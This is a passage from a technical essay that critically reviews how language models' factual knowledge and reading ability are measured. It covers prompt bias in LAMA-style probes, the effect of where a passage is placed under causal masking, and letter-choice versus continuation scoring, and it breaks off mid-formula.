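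Shin and colleagues concluded that BERT contains more factual knowledge than earlier estimates suggested, and Liu and colleagues drew a similar conclusion. But the P-tuning results give a reason for doubt, because training all of BERT-base's parameters gave 51.6% on the smaller set of facts, almost the same as P-tuning. Liu and colleagues think that full training may make a model forget facts, while P-tuning only brings out what is stored. That is possible, but the similar scores could also mean that P-tuning learned the same things as full training did.

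LPAQA's gains shrank or disappeared under a second measure of accuracy. Jiang and colleagues also computed accuracy separately for each distinct answer and averaged the results, so that "French", the answer to more than half of the questions about native language, counts no more than any other language. By this measure, always giving the most common answer scores 2.2% instead of 22.0%. The prompts that had raised BERT-base from 31.1% to 34.1% scored 22.8%, the same as the handwritten ones. Combining many prompts still helped, but by 3.8 points instead of 8.5.

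### What a prompt can learn from its training facts

Zhong and colleagues show that the facts used in the searches can help predict the test answers, even though none of those facts are in the test. They fitted two simple programs to the facts that AutoPrompt had trained on. One always gives the most common answer for the relation, and got 17.3% of the LAMA facts right. The other, a Naive Bayes classifier, also uses the words in the subject's name, and got 24.6%. It learned, for instance, that anything with "football" in its name is probably a member of FIFA, and that Chevrolet makes the Chevrolet Impala.

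Their next control tested whether prompts can pick up such patterns. They ran the prompt searches on a network with the same architecture as BERT-base but random parameters. It had not been trained on any text, so it had no facts to recall. AutoPrompt produced no correct answers, but OptiPrompt scored 19.9%, compared with 50.8% for the trained BERT on the same reduced set of facts. Most of the random network's correct answers came from a prompt that produced the most common answer for every subject.

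AutoPrompt may still have the same fault despite its score of zero, because the pattern may be easier for a search to exploit in a network that already associates words with each other. For six relations, AutoPrompt found prompts that made the trained BERT give the most common answer more than 95% of the time. Shin and colleagues had tried to prevent this by banning proper nouns and correct answers from the prompts. For the relation "position held", the search still produced "[X] explorers voting municipal → consecrated [MASK]", which makes BERT answer "bishop" for every person in the test. That prompt scored 27.2%, the share of bishops in the test, compared with 8.0% for the handwritten prompt.

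Prompts in ordinary English can have the same problem. LPAQA's version of this prompt, "[X] has the position of a [MASK]", only adds the word "a" to the handwritten one, but this raised the share of "bishop" answers from 9.5% to 50.9%.

Zhong and colleagues then divided the facts in LAMA into two groups. A fact is "easy" if Naive Bayes or either of two partly or wholly randomized BERTs can predict it after training on the same facts as the prompts, and "hard" otherwise.

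| Prompts | All 34,039 facts | 10,546 easy facts | 23,493 hard facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 31.1 | 41.5 | 24.3 |
| LPAQA | 34.1 | 47.0 | 25.6 |
| AutoPrompt (five triggers) | 42.2 | 68.2 | 26.7 |
| OptiPrompt | 48.6 | 75.6 | 33.0 |

AutoPrompt gained 26.7 points on the easy facts and only 2.4 on the hard ones, so most of its improvement probably came from learning the answer distribution. OptiPrompt's gain of 8.7 points on the hard facts is harder to explain that way. Still, some correct answers on the hard facts may not come from stored knowledge, because, as Zhong and colleagues point out, their three programs may have missed subtler patterns that a prompt could use. Correct answers on the easy facts aren't necessarily guesses either, since BERT may well have stored who makes the Chevrolet Impala.

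The control also helps in comparing models. With OptiPrompt, BERT-large scored 52.7%, about two points more than BERT-base, but a random network the size of BERT-large did slightly worse than one the size of BERT-base. BERT-large is therefore unlikely to lead because it learns better from the training facts.

### Prompts that match the answer key

Handwritten prompts aren't fitted to training facts, but they can still favour certain answers by accident. In *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) built a second test, WIKI-UNI, which has the same 41 relations as T-REx but makes all the answers to a given relation equally frequent. With the handwritten prompts, BERT-large scored 30.36% on LAMA and 16.47% on WIKI-UNI.

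BERT-large's answers hardly changed to fit the new test. The five most common correct answers for each relation cover only 7.78% of the facts in WIKI-UNI on average, but BERT-large's five most frequent answers made up 52.18% of its predictions. To find out where these answers came from, Cao and colleagues hid the subject as well, as in "[MASK] was born in [MASK]". In more than half of the relations, the distributions of answers with and without the subject had a correlation above 0.6. They describe BERT's method as "guided guessing", in which the prompt suggests some likely answers and the subject moderately influences the choice.

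This explains why some strange mined prompts scored best. For the relation "work location", the sensible prompt "[X] used to work in [Y]" scored 11.01%, while "[X] was born in [Y]" scored 40.25%. Cao and colleagues gave the model each prompt without a subject and measured how far its distribution of answers was from the answer key's, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. The divergence was 19.07 for "used to work in" and 2.21 for "was born in". Averaged over all relations, the prompts with the smallest divergence also had the highest scores.

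Cao and colleagues conclude that good results on LAMA mainly reflect prompts that happen to fit the dataset. Their evidence for bias is strong, but "mainly" overstates it. WIKI-UNI, where all answers are equally frequent, contains more rare answers, and BERT's training text contains less about those. Part of the drop to 16.47% may therefore reflect harder facts. Even that score is almost ten times the 1.68% that would come from always giving the most common answer.

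A small change in wording can also make clear what kind of answer the test accepts. The handwritten prompt for citizenship was "[X] is [Y] citizen", and BERT-large scored 0.00% with it. The natural English word for that blank would be "Norwegian", but the answer key has "Norway". With "[X] returned to [Y]", which takes a place name, the score was 43.58%. Some of that gain must come from guessing common countries, but the 0.00% score certainly didn't mean that BERT-large had no information about anyone's nationality.

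### What is left of the lower bound

A score is a true lower bound only if every correct answer comes from a stored fact. Even with handwritten prompts, BERT can guess some answers from names, for example that a person with an Italian-sounding name was born in Rome. Poerner and colleagues removed the questions with such helpful names from LAMA. Zhong and colleagues reported that on the remaining questions, BERT-base scored 21.8% with the handwritten prompts, less than the 23.8% from always giving the most common answer. OptiPrompt reached 38.4%.

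A bad prompt can hide what a model knows. One of LAMA's templates for continents is "[X] is located in [MASK]". Given Snowdon, BERT-base answered "Wales", which is true, but the answer key has "Europe". On the hard facts about continents, the handwritten prompt scored 3.0%, while OptiPrompt, which searches for a better prompt, scored 50.7%. OptiPrompt's prompt apparently led BERT to answer with a continent, which the handwritten one doesn't specify. It also led BERT to favour the most common continent, so BERT's answer for Snowdon became "Antarctica".

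A question can supply the same information without any training. For the relation between places and their countries, Liu and colleagues compared four prompts on BERT-base:

| Prompt | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| [X] is located in [MASK]. | 31.29 |
| [X] is located in which country or state? [MASK]. | 19.78 |
| [X] is located in which country? [MASK]. | 31.40 |
| [X] is located in which country? In [MASK]. | 51.08 |

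Asking for a country made almost no difference until the wording included "In", which made a place name a natural continuation. The 20-point gain can't come from training facts, because the search covered only a handful of English phrases. However, a prompt that leads to countries may still favour the common ones.

The lower-bound claim is therefore defensible only as a claim about failures, since a model that fails on one prompt may succeed on another. The percentage can be too high or too low, because guesses raise it and unsuitable prompts lower it, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which effect is larger.

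### The same fact in several wordings

If BERT has stored a fact, it should give the same answer whether the prompt is "Seinfeld originally aired on [MASK]" or "Seinfeld premiered on [MASK]". Elazar, Kassner and colleagues tested this in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (2021) with ParaRel, a set of 328 prompts, written or checked by experts, for 38 relations. They measured consistency on the 31 relations in which each subject has a single correct answer. For each fact, they compared the model's answers to every pair of prompts and counted how often the two matched, whether or not they were correct. The model could choose only from words that are the correct answer for at least one subject in the same relation.

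BERT-large gave the same answer to 61.1% of the pairs. Its accuracy depends a great deal on what counts as success:

| Rule for counting a fact as correct | BERT-large | Always the most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right with every prompt | 29.5 | 23.1 |
| Right with the original LAMA prompt | 48.1 | 23.1 |
| Right with at least one prompt | 65.7 | 23.2 |

Under the strictest rule, BERT-large scores only 6.4 points above a program that uses no information about the subjects. That program is perfectly consistent, so consistency alone is not evidence of knowledge. The most generous rule gives the model about nine chances per fact on average, and prompts with different biases will produce some correct answers by luck. When BERT-large answered at least one prompt about a fact correctly, it gave the same answer to both prompts in 65.2% of pairs, compared with 48.1% for the other facts. If a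 fact were fully stored and every wording could retrieve it, agreement would be 100%.

Elazar and colleagues take the 34% of facts that no prompt elicited as evidence that a large part of T-REx isn't stored in BERT. This is a better argument than one failed prompt would be, because they tried several natural wordings and gave the model a short list of possible answers. It still isn't proof, since every prompt uses the same name for a given subject, and a different name can also change the answer.

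The short list also makes it easier to mistake a correct answer for knowledge. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's `Factual' Predictions* (2022) cites a hypothesis by Dufter and colleagues that models largely pick the allowed word whose embedding is most similar to the subject's. *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (2023) uses an improved version of ParaRel but still restricts answers to a list of allowed words.

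### When wording changes which model is best

Unfair prompts would matter less if they affected all models equally. *Can Prompt Probe Pretrained Language Models?* (Cao, Lin and colleagues, 2022) tested this on 32 LAMA relations, each with at least five equivalent prompts. The table gives the average scores with the least and most successful prompt for each relation.

| Model | Worst prompts | Original LAMA prompts | Best prompts |
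|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 23.45 | 39.08 | 46.73 |
| RoBERTa-large | 15.64 | 32.27 | 41.35 |
| BART-large | 16.21 | 27.68 | 38.93 |
| GPT2-xl | 11.19 | 24.19 | 33.52 |

BERT-large leads in every column, but with its worst prompts it scores lower than every other model does with its best. The differences are larger on single relations. On the relation for the languages a person speaks, BERT-large's score ranges from 3.90% to 65.44% depending on the prompt. The models' ranking changes with the prompt in 31 of the 32 relations.

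Cao and colleagues explain this with a causal diagram in which the model's training text affects the test in three ways. One is prompt preference bias, where a model does better with prompts that resemble its training text. Another is instance verbalization bias, where it does better with familiar names. For example, BERT-large answered "Washington" when asked for the capital of "the U.S." but "Chicago" when asked for the capital of "America". All four models kept the same answer under different names for fewer than 40% of facts on average.

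Sample disparity bias, the third influence, arises because models are trained on different texts. BERT's training text included Wikipedia, the source of LAMA's sentences, but GPT-2's did not. Cao and colleagues trained both models further on 99,000 sentences. When all of these came from the Wikipedia passages that accompany LAMA, BERT-base rose from 37.13% to 40.15% and the smallest GPT-2 from 16.88% to 26.82%, which narrowed the gap from about 20 points to 13. Those passages state many of the tested facts, so GPT-2 was partly learning the answers. That supports their point, because no model, whatever its architecture, can be expected to supply a fact missing from its training text.

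Their remedy is to average over wordings:

P(E | do(M = m), R = r) is the sum of P(p, x) × P(E | m, r, p, x) over all prompts p and names x.

E is the test result, m is the model and r is the relation. The "do" means the tester sets the model independently of everything else, so its preferred wordings no longer affect the comparison. Nobody knows how common each combination of prompt and name is, so Cao and colleagues treat them as equally likely and average over a random sample. They ranked eight models on 1,000 random selections of 20 relations. The most frequent complete ranking came up in 5.5% of the runs with one random prompt and name each time, and in 68.5% with averaging.

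Averaging over prompts makes the comparison much more repeatable, but not necessarily fairer, because the pool of prompts could suit one model better than another. The facts still come from LAMA, so a model trained on Wikipedia keeps its advantage.

### Templates and natural sentences

A tester can also take an existing sentence and hide the answer, instead of rewriting a template. In *Comparing Template-based and Template-free Language Model Probing*, Shaier, Bennett and colleagues (2024) tested both approaches on 16 encoder models and ten datasets, four with templates and six with natural sentences. Seven of the models were trained on general English, three on biomedical text only, and six on both. To allow answers of several tokens, the researchers ranked all the answers in a dataset by their average log-probability.

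Google-RE and T-REx have both a template and a natural sentence from Wikipedia for the same facts, so the two scores are directly comparable. On Google-RE, the models averaged 2.5% with templates and 9.4% with natural sentences. On T-REx, they averaged 11% and 21%. In the results table, BERT-large scored 30% with templates and 56% with natural sentences on T-REx, but the second figure is 72% in the paper's text.

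The higher scores on natural sentences may not be a better measure of what the models know, because natural sentences contain extra clues. A template gives only "Tan Jiexi (born [MASK])", while the Wikipedia sentence adds that Tan is a Chinese singer-songwriter from Shenzhen, born on December 2. The general models had also trained on Wikipedia and may have memorized the sentence. Templates, however, led models to give the same answer more often. For Bio ClinicalBERT, a model trained on hospital notes, the share of its most frequent answer rose by roughly 40% when templates replaced natural sentences. Shaier and colleagues suggest that the model relies on the words that are the same in every prompt, which fits the guided guessing that Cao and colleagues had found in BERT.

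Shaier and colleagues stress that models often rank differently with templates than with natural sentences. Bioformer, a biomedical model, came 7th of 16 on Google-RE with natural sentences and 15th with templates. But its template score was 0.1%, and most of the models near it were also close to zero, so this is another floor effect, where a handful of facts could move a model several places. BERT-large, however, came first on all the general datasets in both formats.

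They also report that models with lower perplexity, meaning that they assign higher probability to the test sentences, do better on natural sentences but worse on templates. The correlations rest on averages for six and four datasets, and neither is statistically significant, so this odd result may not hold.

To rule out memorized sentences, Shaier and colleagues built a new dataset of 88,666 sentences from biomedical abstracts that were published after all their biomedical models. The models had to fill in the name of a gene or a chemical. On the gene sentences, Bioformer got 38% right and BERT-large 7.5%, although BERT-large has about eight times as many parameters. The three models trained only on biomedical text were also the top three on both biomedical datasets with templates, where no model scored above 5%.

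## Experiments that add, remove or move context

Testers often add context to a blank or question, such as instructions, solved examples or a passage to read. This context can raise a score by showing what kind of answer the test accepts, by supplying evidence the model can use to work out the answer, or by revealing the answer.

BERT-large completes the LAMA prompt "Giacomo Tedesco plays in [MASK] position" with "center". Adding a line such as "Manuel Neuer plays in goalkeeper position" would give no information about Tedesco, but it would show that the answer should be a football position. *How Context Affects Language Models' Factual Predictions* (Petroni, Lewis and colleagues, 2020) tried two real passages instead. With one that mentions Tedesco is a footballer at the club Reggina, BERT correctly changed its answer to "midfielder". The other passage says that Tedesco is a midfielder,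 so BERT could copy the word.

With the line about Neuer, a correct answer would still have to come from what the model learned in training or from a guess, whereas with either passage the test at least partly measures reading comprehension.

### Adding a passage to a blank

Petroni and colleagues tested BERT-large without further training by adding several kinds of passage to LAMA's prompts, each placed after the statement with the blank. The "oracle" passages are the Wikipedia snippets that accompany LAMA's facts, and they often contain the answer. A search system retrieved other passages, and a decoder wrote a further set. The misleading passages were oracle passages about a different subject, with a different answer to the same kind of question.

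| Passage | Google-RE (%) | T-REx (%) | SQuAD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.5 | 32.3 | 17.4 |
| Misleading | 9.5 | 31.8 | 17.4 |
| Written by a decoder | 5.3 | 31.1 | 15.8 |
| Retrieved | 40.8 | 43.1 | 34.3 |
| Oracle | 78.0 | 62.6 | 61.7 |

The largest gain was on birth dates, where BERT-large went from 1.4% to 98.1% with the oracle passages. The higher score reflects finding the year in the text rather than remembering it.

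Most of the gain from retrieved passages came from those that contained the answer. On T-REx, passages with the answer improved 14.0% of BERT's answers and worsened 2.4%, while passages without it improved 3.2% and worsened 3.9%.

In the study that introduced WIKI-UNI, Cao and colleagues used the same search system but put the passage before the blank. BERT-large's accuracy rose from 30.36% to 41.44%. It rose from 34.83% to 64.13% where the passage contained the answer, and fell from 25.37% to 23.26% where it didn't. When the team masked the answer wherever it appeared in a passage, overall accuracy was still 35.66%, so about half of the gain remained.

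Adding a passage still raised BERT's score when the answer was masked in it. "Knowledgeable or Educated Guess? Revisiting Language Models as Knowledge Bases" attributes this gain to "implicit" leakage, in which the remaining text gives the answer away. BERT could restore the masked answer from the remaining text in 60% of the passages, and on those facts the passage raised its score from 39.58% to 60.82%. On the other facts, the score rose only from 28.84% to 35.83%.

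Some of this seems to be inference from evidence rather than leakage, as when a passage describes someone's career at Italian clubs and BERT infers that the person is Italian. BERT may also have restored some of the hidden words from memory, since it was trained on Wikipedia. Even without a passage, it did better on the facts whose hidden words it could restore, which suggests that it had stored more of them. In those cases the passage may have worked mainly as a better prompt.

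A formatting marker can determine whether BERT uses a passage at all. Petroni and colleagues normally put the separator [SEP] between the statement and the passage and labelled them as two segments. Misleading passages then lowered BERT's score by only 0.5 points on average, compared with 12.4 points without this separation. This is probably because BERT was also trained to judge whether one piece of text follows another. It classed only 14% of the misleading passages on T-REx as a continuation, compared with 90% of the retrieved ones. RoBERTa, which never had this training, was more easily misled, but the models differ in other ways too, so this comparison is only suggestive.

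### Examples as a hint about the type of answer

Cao and colleagues also put ten solved examples, such as "Obama was born in Hawaii", before each blank and made sure none contained the correct answer. BERT-large's accuracy rose from 30.36% to 36.23%.

To find out why, they identified the type of answer each relation requires, such as a city or a religion, and ranked the correct answer only among candidates of that type. If the examples helped BERT recall facts, the correct answer should have moved up this list. It moved up for 33% of the facts, moved down for 31% and kept the same rank for the rest. The examples had helped BERT choose the right type of answer, but had not helped it pick out the correct one among candidates of that type.

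The clearest case is citizenship, where the handwritten prompt had failed completely because its wording called for a nationality instead of a country. Adding examples raised the score by 43.37 points, and every corrected answer had changed type. Improving the wording without adding examples had raised the score by almost exactly the same amount.

In a zero-shot test, an instruction like "Name a country" could give much the same hint. A model that gets such a hint has an advantage over one that has to guess what kind of answer the tester wants, even though the hint adds no knowledge of the subject.

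### Moving the same passage

The experiments so far changed the amount of information in the prompt. Ok and Lee changed only the order of the text. They tested 21 decoder models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, on four multiple-choice reading tests. They placed the passage either before or after the question and options, then compared the probabilities of A, B, C and D at the end of the prompt.

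| Test | Passage first (%) | Passage last (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LogiQA (logic problems from a civil service exam) | 39.08 | 32.94 |
| SciQ (school science) | 94.16 | 86.89 |
| RACE-M (English exams, middle school) | 74.32 | 49.57 |
| RACE-H (English exams, high school) | 69.48 | 48.76 |
| Average | 69.26 | 54.54 |

The effect also appears without lettered options. In *It Is Not About What You Say*, Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense (2024) had nine decoder models write their answers freely. Average accuracy was 49.90% with the passage before the question and 36.44% with the question first.

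Ok and Lee attribute the loss to the causal mask, the restriction that lets each token in a decoder draw only on itself and earlier tokens. A decoder represents each token by an internal state, a list of numbers that it updates layer by layer. Because of the mask, the state at position t is a function of the text up to that point:

h_t = f(x_1, …, x_t).

Suppose a story tells how Anna missed the bus and cycled to school, and the question is how Anna got there. One option is "by bicycle". If the story comes first, the state for "bicycle" can already reflect the fact that the story supports this option. If the story comes last, then

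h_options = f(question, options),

and the state for "bicycle" has to be the same whatever the story says. The model can still use the story when it chooses a letter, because the final position draws on the whole prompt. But it has to work with options that it processed without the story.

Some comparison between passage and options could happen before that final step, although Ok and Lee conclude that all of it has to happen there. The words of the story come after the question and options, so their states can draw on both, and the state for "cycled" could register a match with "by bicycle". The causal mask still keeps the states for the question and options from drawing on the story, and only experiments can show how much a decoder loses as a result.

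### Testing the causal-mask explanation

The evidence weighs against two simpler explanations for the loss. When Ok and Lee asked decoders to repeat the options, the answers were correct 94.7% of the time with the passage last and 93.5% with it first, so forgetting the options over a long passage probably isn't the cause. Unfamiliarity with having the passage last is also less likely, because five solved examples in that order raised accuracy by only 3.1 points, and the loss was about the same with and without instruction tuning. It remains possible, though, because five examples are few compared with all the exam papers in a model's training text that print the passage first.

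If a decoder can't use a passage placed last, deleting the passage should make no difference. On average, accuracy was almost the same without the passage as with it last. It was also far above chance, which isn't unusual for reading tests. *World Knowledge in Multiple Choice Reading Comprehension* (Liusie and Raina, 2022) describes how systems use general knowledge to answer such questions without the text. In *Analysis of the Cambridge Multiple-Choice Questions Reading Dataset* (2023), a system trained without passages scored 59.4% on a version of RACE, compared with 86.8% for one that had them. The score with the passage last may therefore mostly reflect a decoder's prior knowledge or guessing.

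Other results in the same paper show that a late passage can still help. Gemini 3 Flash, a commercial model, scored 87.4% with the passage first, 75.5% with it last and 66.4% without it, so it kept almost half of the benefit when the passage came last. Ten smaller decoders kept about three quarters of the benefit when they wrote free answers to SQuAD questions, with F1 scores of 61.2 with the passage first, 49.5 with it last and 17.3 without it. This is consistent with models using the question as they process a late passage. Copying an answer from the passage may also be easier than matching it to an option.

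**Blocking attention.** Attention is the mechanism by which one token draws on another. Ok and Lee put the passage first but blocked the options' attention to it, leaving everything else unchanged. Average accuracy fell from 69.26% to 42.46%, which is 12 points lower than with the passage last. So the block did more than imitate the other order. Averaging the paper's results for single models by family shows where the extra damage occurred:

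| Family | Points lost by moving the passage last | Points lost by blocking attention |
|---|---|---|
| Llama (6 models) | 13 | 13 |
| Gemma (4 models) | 14 | 11 |
| Qwen (11 models) | 16 | 40 |

For Llama and Gemma, the block lowered accuracy about as much as the change of order did, as the explanation predicts. For Qwen, it apparently disrupted something else. Qwen2.5-3B scored 93% on SciQ with the passage last, but 24.5% with the block, which is chance level. The paper's text gives losses of 25 to 28 points for all three families, which conflicts with its detailed results.

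**Patching internal states.** In the reverse experiment, Ok and Lee gave the options information from the passage even though the passage came last. They ran each question in both orders, then copied the options' states in the middle and later layers from the passage-first run into the passage-last run. Average accuracy rose from 54.54% to 60.49%, so the copied states contained something useful. Qwen3-4B gained over 16 points, while the Llama models lost one point on average.

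Repeating the options after the passage can give a similar benefit without access to the model's internals. It helped all 21 models and raised average accuracy to 62.76%, closing more than half of the gap to the passage-first score. It also restores the usual order of passage and then options, so this test can't distinguish the effect of the causal mask from the effect of an unfamiliar order.

*Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025) repeated the entire prompt for seven commercial models, including versions of Gemini, GPT and Claude. Accuracy rose significantly in 47 of 70 model-test combinations and fell significantly in none. The gains were larger when the answer options came before the question. Padding the prompt with full stops to the same length didn't help, so the benefit came from the repeated words, not the extra length.

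Asking the models to reason step by step also narrowed the gap between the two orders, from 14.7 points to 7.5. This is weak support, because the scores in both orders were lower than before and came from a different scoring method. Gemini's result is more convincing, because its gap shrank from 11.8 points to 2.0 while both scores rose.

Ok and Lee found larger losses on tests with longer passages, but that may be because accuracy had less room to fall on the tests with short ones. On LogiQA, the decoders weren't far above chance to begin with, and on SciQ, Gemini answered 92.7% of the questions correctly without any passage. The loss was also larger when the correct answer was A (22.4 points) than when it was D (9.9 points). The paper attributes this to D's position next to the passage. Under the causal mask, however, neither A nor D can attend to a later passage, so something else must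 contribute, perhaps a preference for certain letters.

Decoders may be able to learn to avoid this loss, despite the causal mask, if their training requires them to use a passage that comes after the question. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Analyze NLP Classification Tasks* (2024) found that, in a Llama-2 model fine-tuned for reading tests, reversing the order of passage and question didn't change how much each influenced the answer.

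### Encoders at chance level

If the causal mask is responsible, models that read in both directions should score about the same in either order. In Ok and Lee's comparison, scores for the encoders BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT barely fell, but they were near chance in both orders and so had little room to fall.

These encoders had no instruction tuning, and they had to complete the sentence "Among A, B, C, D, the answer is [MASK]," which must be rare in their training text. Clavié and colleagues got 33.11% on MMLU from RoBERTa-large, one of the encoders that scored at chance here, using the tuning that took ModernBERT to 43%. Running those tuned models in both orders would be a much better test, provided they also score well above chance on the reading questions.

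The experiments with blanks give some indication of how moving the passage affects results. BERT-large gained 10.8 points on T-REx when Petroni and colleagues put the passage after the blank, and 11.1 points when Cao and colleagues put it before. BERT used the passage in both cases, so the similar gains aren't a floor effect. However, the two set-ups weren't identical, and neither included answer options for the passage to inform.

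### Flan-T5 and Dream

Flan-T5's encoder reads the whole prompt in both directions. Its four versions averaged 68.0% with the passage first, close to the decoders' 69.3%, and their average fell by only 2.3 points when the passage came last.

Flan-T5 was probably trained on some of these datasets, which may have made it less sensitive to the prompt's layout. *SMART* (2024) lists a task made from RACE-H in the FLAN collection, which was used to instruction-tune Flan-T5. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) includes SciQ in the training data for T0, an earlier model, and *Transformer models* (2023) names a T0 collection among Flan-T5's sources.

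Dream, a masked diffusion model that generates text by filling in blanks, allows a closer comparison. In *Dream 7B*, Ye, Xie and colleagues (2025) started with the parameters of Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary decoder, kept its layout and trained the model on 580 billion tokens to restore masked words from the text on both sides. Ok and Lee tested Dream and Qwen2.5-7B, along with FalconMamba, which reads from left to right but doesn't use attention.

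| Model | Reads in both directions? | Passage first (%) | Passage last (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | 81.9 | 65.5 |
| Dream-7B | Yes | 77.6 | 78.0 |
| FalconMamba-7B | No | 72.2 | 54.0 |
| Flan-T5-XL | Yes, in its encoder | 77.4 | 76.0 |
| BERT-large | Yes | 22.3 | 21.7 |

Dream did slightly worse than Qwen with the passage first and much better with it last. It scored 61.6% without a passage, so it used the passage in both positions. Dream's extra training also changed its training data and method, so the two models differ in more than the attention mask. Even so, the comparison is the paper's best evidence that the direction in which a model processes text causes most of the drop in score. FalconMamba's 18-point drop suggests that the problem comes from left-to-right processing in general rather than attention in particular.

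### When one model gets more context than the other

Comparing two models on the same passages can be misleading, because one may also be able to answer from stored knowledge. Petroni and colleagues gave BERT-large statements with a blank to fill in, and gave direct questions to DrQA, a question-answering system trained on SQuAD. Both used the same search system. On T-REx, BERT scored 43.1% and DrQA 25.8%, but this gap doesn't show that BERT was better at using the passages, because it scored 32.3% with no passage at all, while DrQA can only pick out words from the passages. On Google-RE, where BERT had much less stored knowledge, DrQA was slightly ahead, at 43.3% against 40.8%.

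The distortion can be larger when only one model gets a passage. BERT-large scores 30 points higher on the same T-REx facts when it gets an oracle passage. A gap that large could arise between an encoder and a decoder that store the same facts if the encoder has to fill a bare blank while the decoder gets instructions and background text. Instructions alone could produce a smaller gap by making the expected type of answer clear.

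A tester can check for this by running each model with and without the added passage. The scores without the passage are the better comparison of stored knowledge, as long as both models get equally clear hints about the type of answer. The improvement from adding the passage reflects reading ability more than stored knowledge.

Giving both models the same prompt isn't always fair. When the passage came last, the decoders lost almost 15 points and Flan-T5 lost about 2. Testing only that order would make Flan-T5 look like a much better reader than decoders that match it when the passage comes first. Testing both orders would reveal the problem.

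## Scoring answer texts versus choosing a letter

A tester can give the same decoder the same multiple-choice question in several formats, changing only how the model has to answer.

### One question in three formats

One question used by Lee and colleagues is "Which option best describes a renewable energy source?", with the options coal, oil, solar and natural gas. In the templates of Qian and colleagues, it looks like this:

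| Format | Prompt | What the scorer compares |
|---|---|---|
| Continuation scoring | The question, then "Answer:" | The probabilities of "Coal", "Oil", "Solar" and "Natural Gas" |
| Lettered options | The question, a list from "A: Coal" to "D: Natural Gas", then "Answer:" | The probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" |
| Hybrid | The question, a list of the four options without letters, then "Answer:" | The probabilities of "Coal", "Oil", "Solar" and "Natural Gas" |

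Continuation scoring presents each option to the model separately, so an option like "none of the above" makes no sense. Lettered options solve this problem because the prompt lists them all together. They also need no length normalization, and the model processes the prompt only once instead of once per option.

Choosing a letter adds a step. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) gives the example "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?", with yellow as option A, and explains that the model has to predict "yellow" and then map it to its letter.

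The hybrid differs from continuation scoring only in showing the options, and from lettered options only in not requiring a letter, so researchers can use it to study each change separately. Most experiments leave it out, so their results combine both effects.

### Eight tests, two formats

Lee and colleagues tested 22 decoders from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, with 0.6 to 24 billion parameters. They ran eight tests in both formats, with length normalization by tokens for the answer texts. These are the average zero-shot scores:

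| Test | Chance level (%) | Lettered options (%) | Continuation scoring (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 25 | 89.1 | 62.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 25 | 77.8 | 41.5 |
| MMLU (exams in 57 subjects) | 25 | 63.6 | 40.1 |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 25 | 73.5 | 43.9 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 20 | 69.4 | 39.7 |
| HellaSwag (endings for a passage) | 25 | 34.4 | 70.8 |
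| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 50 | 60.3 | 78.0 |
| WinoGrande (what a blank refers to) | 50 | 58.1 | 65.6 |

These models do decently on exams and poorly at finishing stories when they are scored on the letter they choose, but the pattern nearly reverses when they are scored on the answer texts as continuations.

Lee and colleagues attribute the pattern to the type of task. Exam questions often ask "which of the following", so the model needs to compare the options. In HellaSwag, the task is to find the most plausible next sentence, which is close to what a decoder does in training.

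The paper's results with solved examples in the prompt are a good test of this explanation. An example shows the model how to answer but doesn't change the type of task, so a gap caused by the task should remain. Most of the gap does remain on MMLU, where one example reduces the lead of choosing a letter from 23.5 points to about 21, averaged over the paper's results for single models. On HellaSwag, however, one example reduces the lead of continuation scoring from 36 points to 9.

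Some models score higher when they choose a letter than when their continuations are scored. Qwen3-14B scored 26.9% on HellaSwag with letters zero-shot, barely above chance. With one example, it scored 87.0% with letters and 75.6% with continuations. Seven of the 22 models did better with letters when given one example. Six were the Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters, and the other was an instruction-tuned Mistral model with 24 billion parameters, which already did better with letters zero-shot (86.3% against 80.7%).

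So these models could compare story endings, but the zero-shot prompt probably didn't make clear that they had to answer with a letter. It gave the passage after "Context:", listed four endings, and closed with "Completion:", a cue to write an ending. Gu and colleagues put the instruction "Choose the best continuation:" before the options in their version.

Many of the other models still did much worse when choosing a letter. Mistral-7B reached 38.3% on HellaSwag with one example and 43.4% with ten, compared with about 80% when scored on continuations. Lee and colleagues are right that examples often fail to remove the gap, but whether they do seems to depend on the model at least as much as on the task.

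The continuation prompts had a similar weakness, because Lee and colleagues left out the words "Question:" and "Answer:". A CommonsenseQA prompt was "Unlike young people, older people can do what?", and the scorer compared how likely "grow shorter" and the other options were as the next words. When the prompt included one example, the average lead of choosing a letter on CommonsenseQA fell from 30 points to 10. Much of the zero-shot gap on this test therefore came from a prompt that didn't show where the answer should begin.

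### Choosing a format for each question

If the wording of a question determines which format works better, a tester could choose the format for each question. Lee and colleagues tried this with human-written rules. They used continuation scoring if an option could complete the question as a sentence, and lettered options if the model had to compare the options. They labelled 200 questions from each test by these rules and trained a small encoder, DeBERTaV3, to sort the rest.

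The results were mostly worse than those from using the better format for the whole test. On OpenBookQA, all 22 models lost accuracy, by 17 points on average. The rules had assigned many questions written as unfinished sentences to continuation scoring, but the models would have done better on them by choosing a letter. This is strong evidence against the idea that such questions suit continuation scoring.

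The team then trained the sorter on the models' own results. They labeled a training question "letters" if the model answered it correctly only with letters, and "continuation" if it did so only with continuation, as long as the model also gave the correct answer a higher probability in that format. When both formats worked, they chose the one with the clearly larger margin. Compared with the better single format, the trained sorter raised accuracy by an average of 5.7 points on HellaSwag, 7.0 on WinoGrande and 7.4 on PIQA. Accuracy on the other tests changed by about a point or less. Lee and colleagues conclude that a fixed format underestimates what models can do.

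There is a serious problem with this conclusion. According to the paper, the sorter's input includes "the index of the answer". If this means the correct answer, the sorter can use it to pick the format. Suppose a model picks A every time it sees lettered options. Its lettered answers are then right whenever the correct answer happens to be A. A sorter that knows the correct answer can send exactly those questions to the lettered format and all others to continuation scoring. The accuracy would be

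q + (1 − q) × c,

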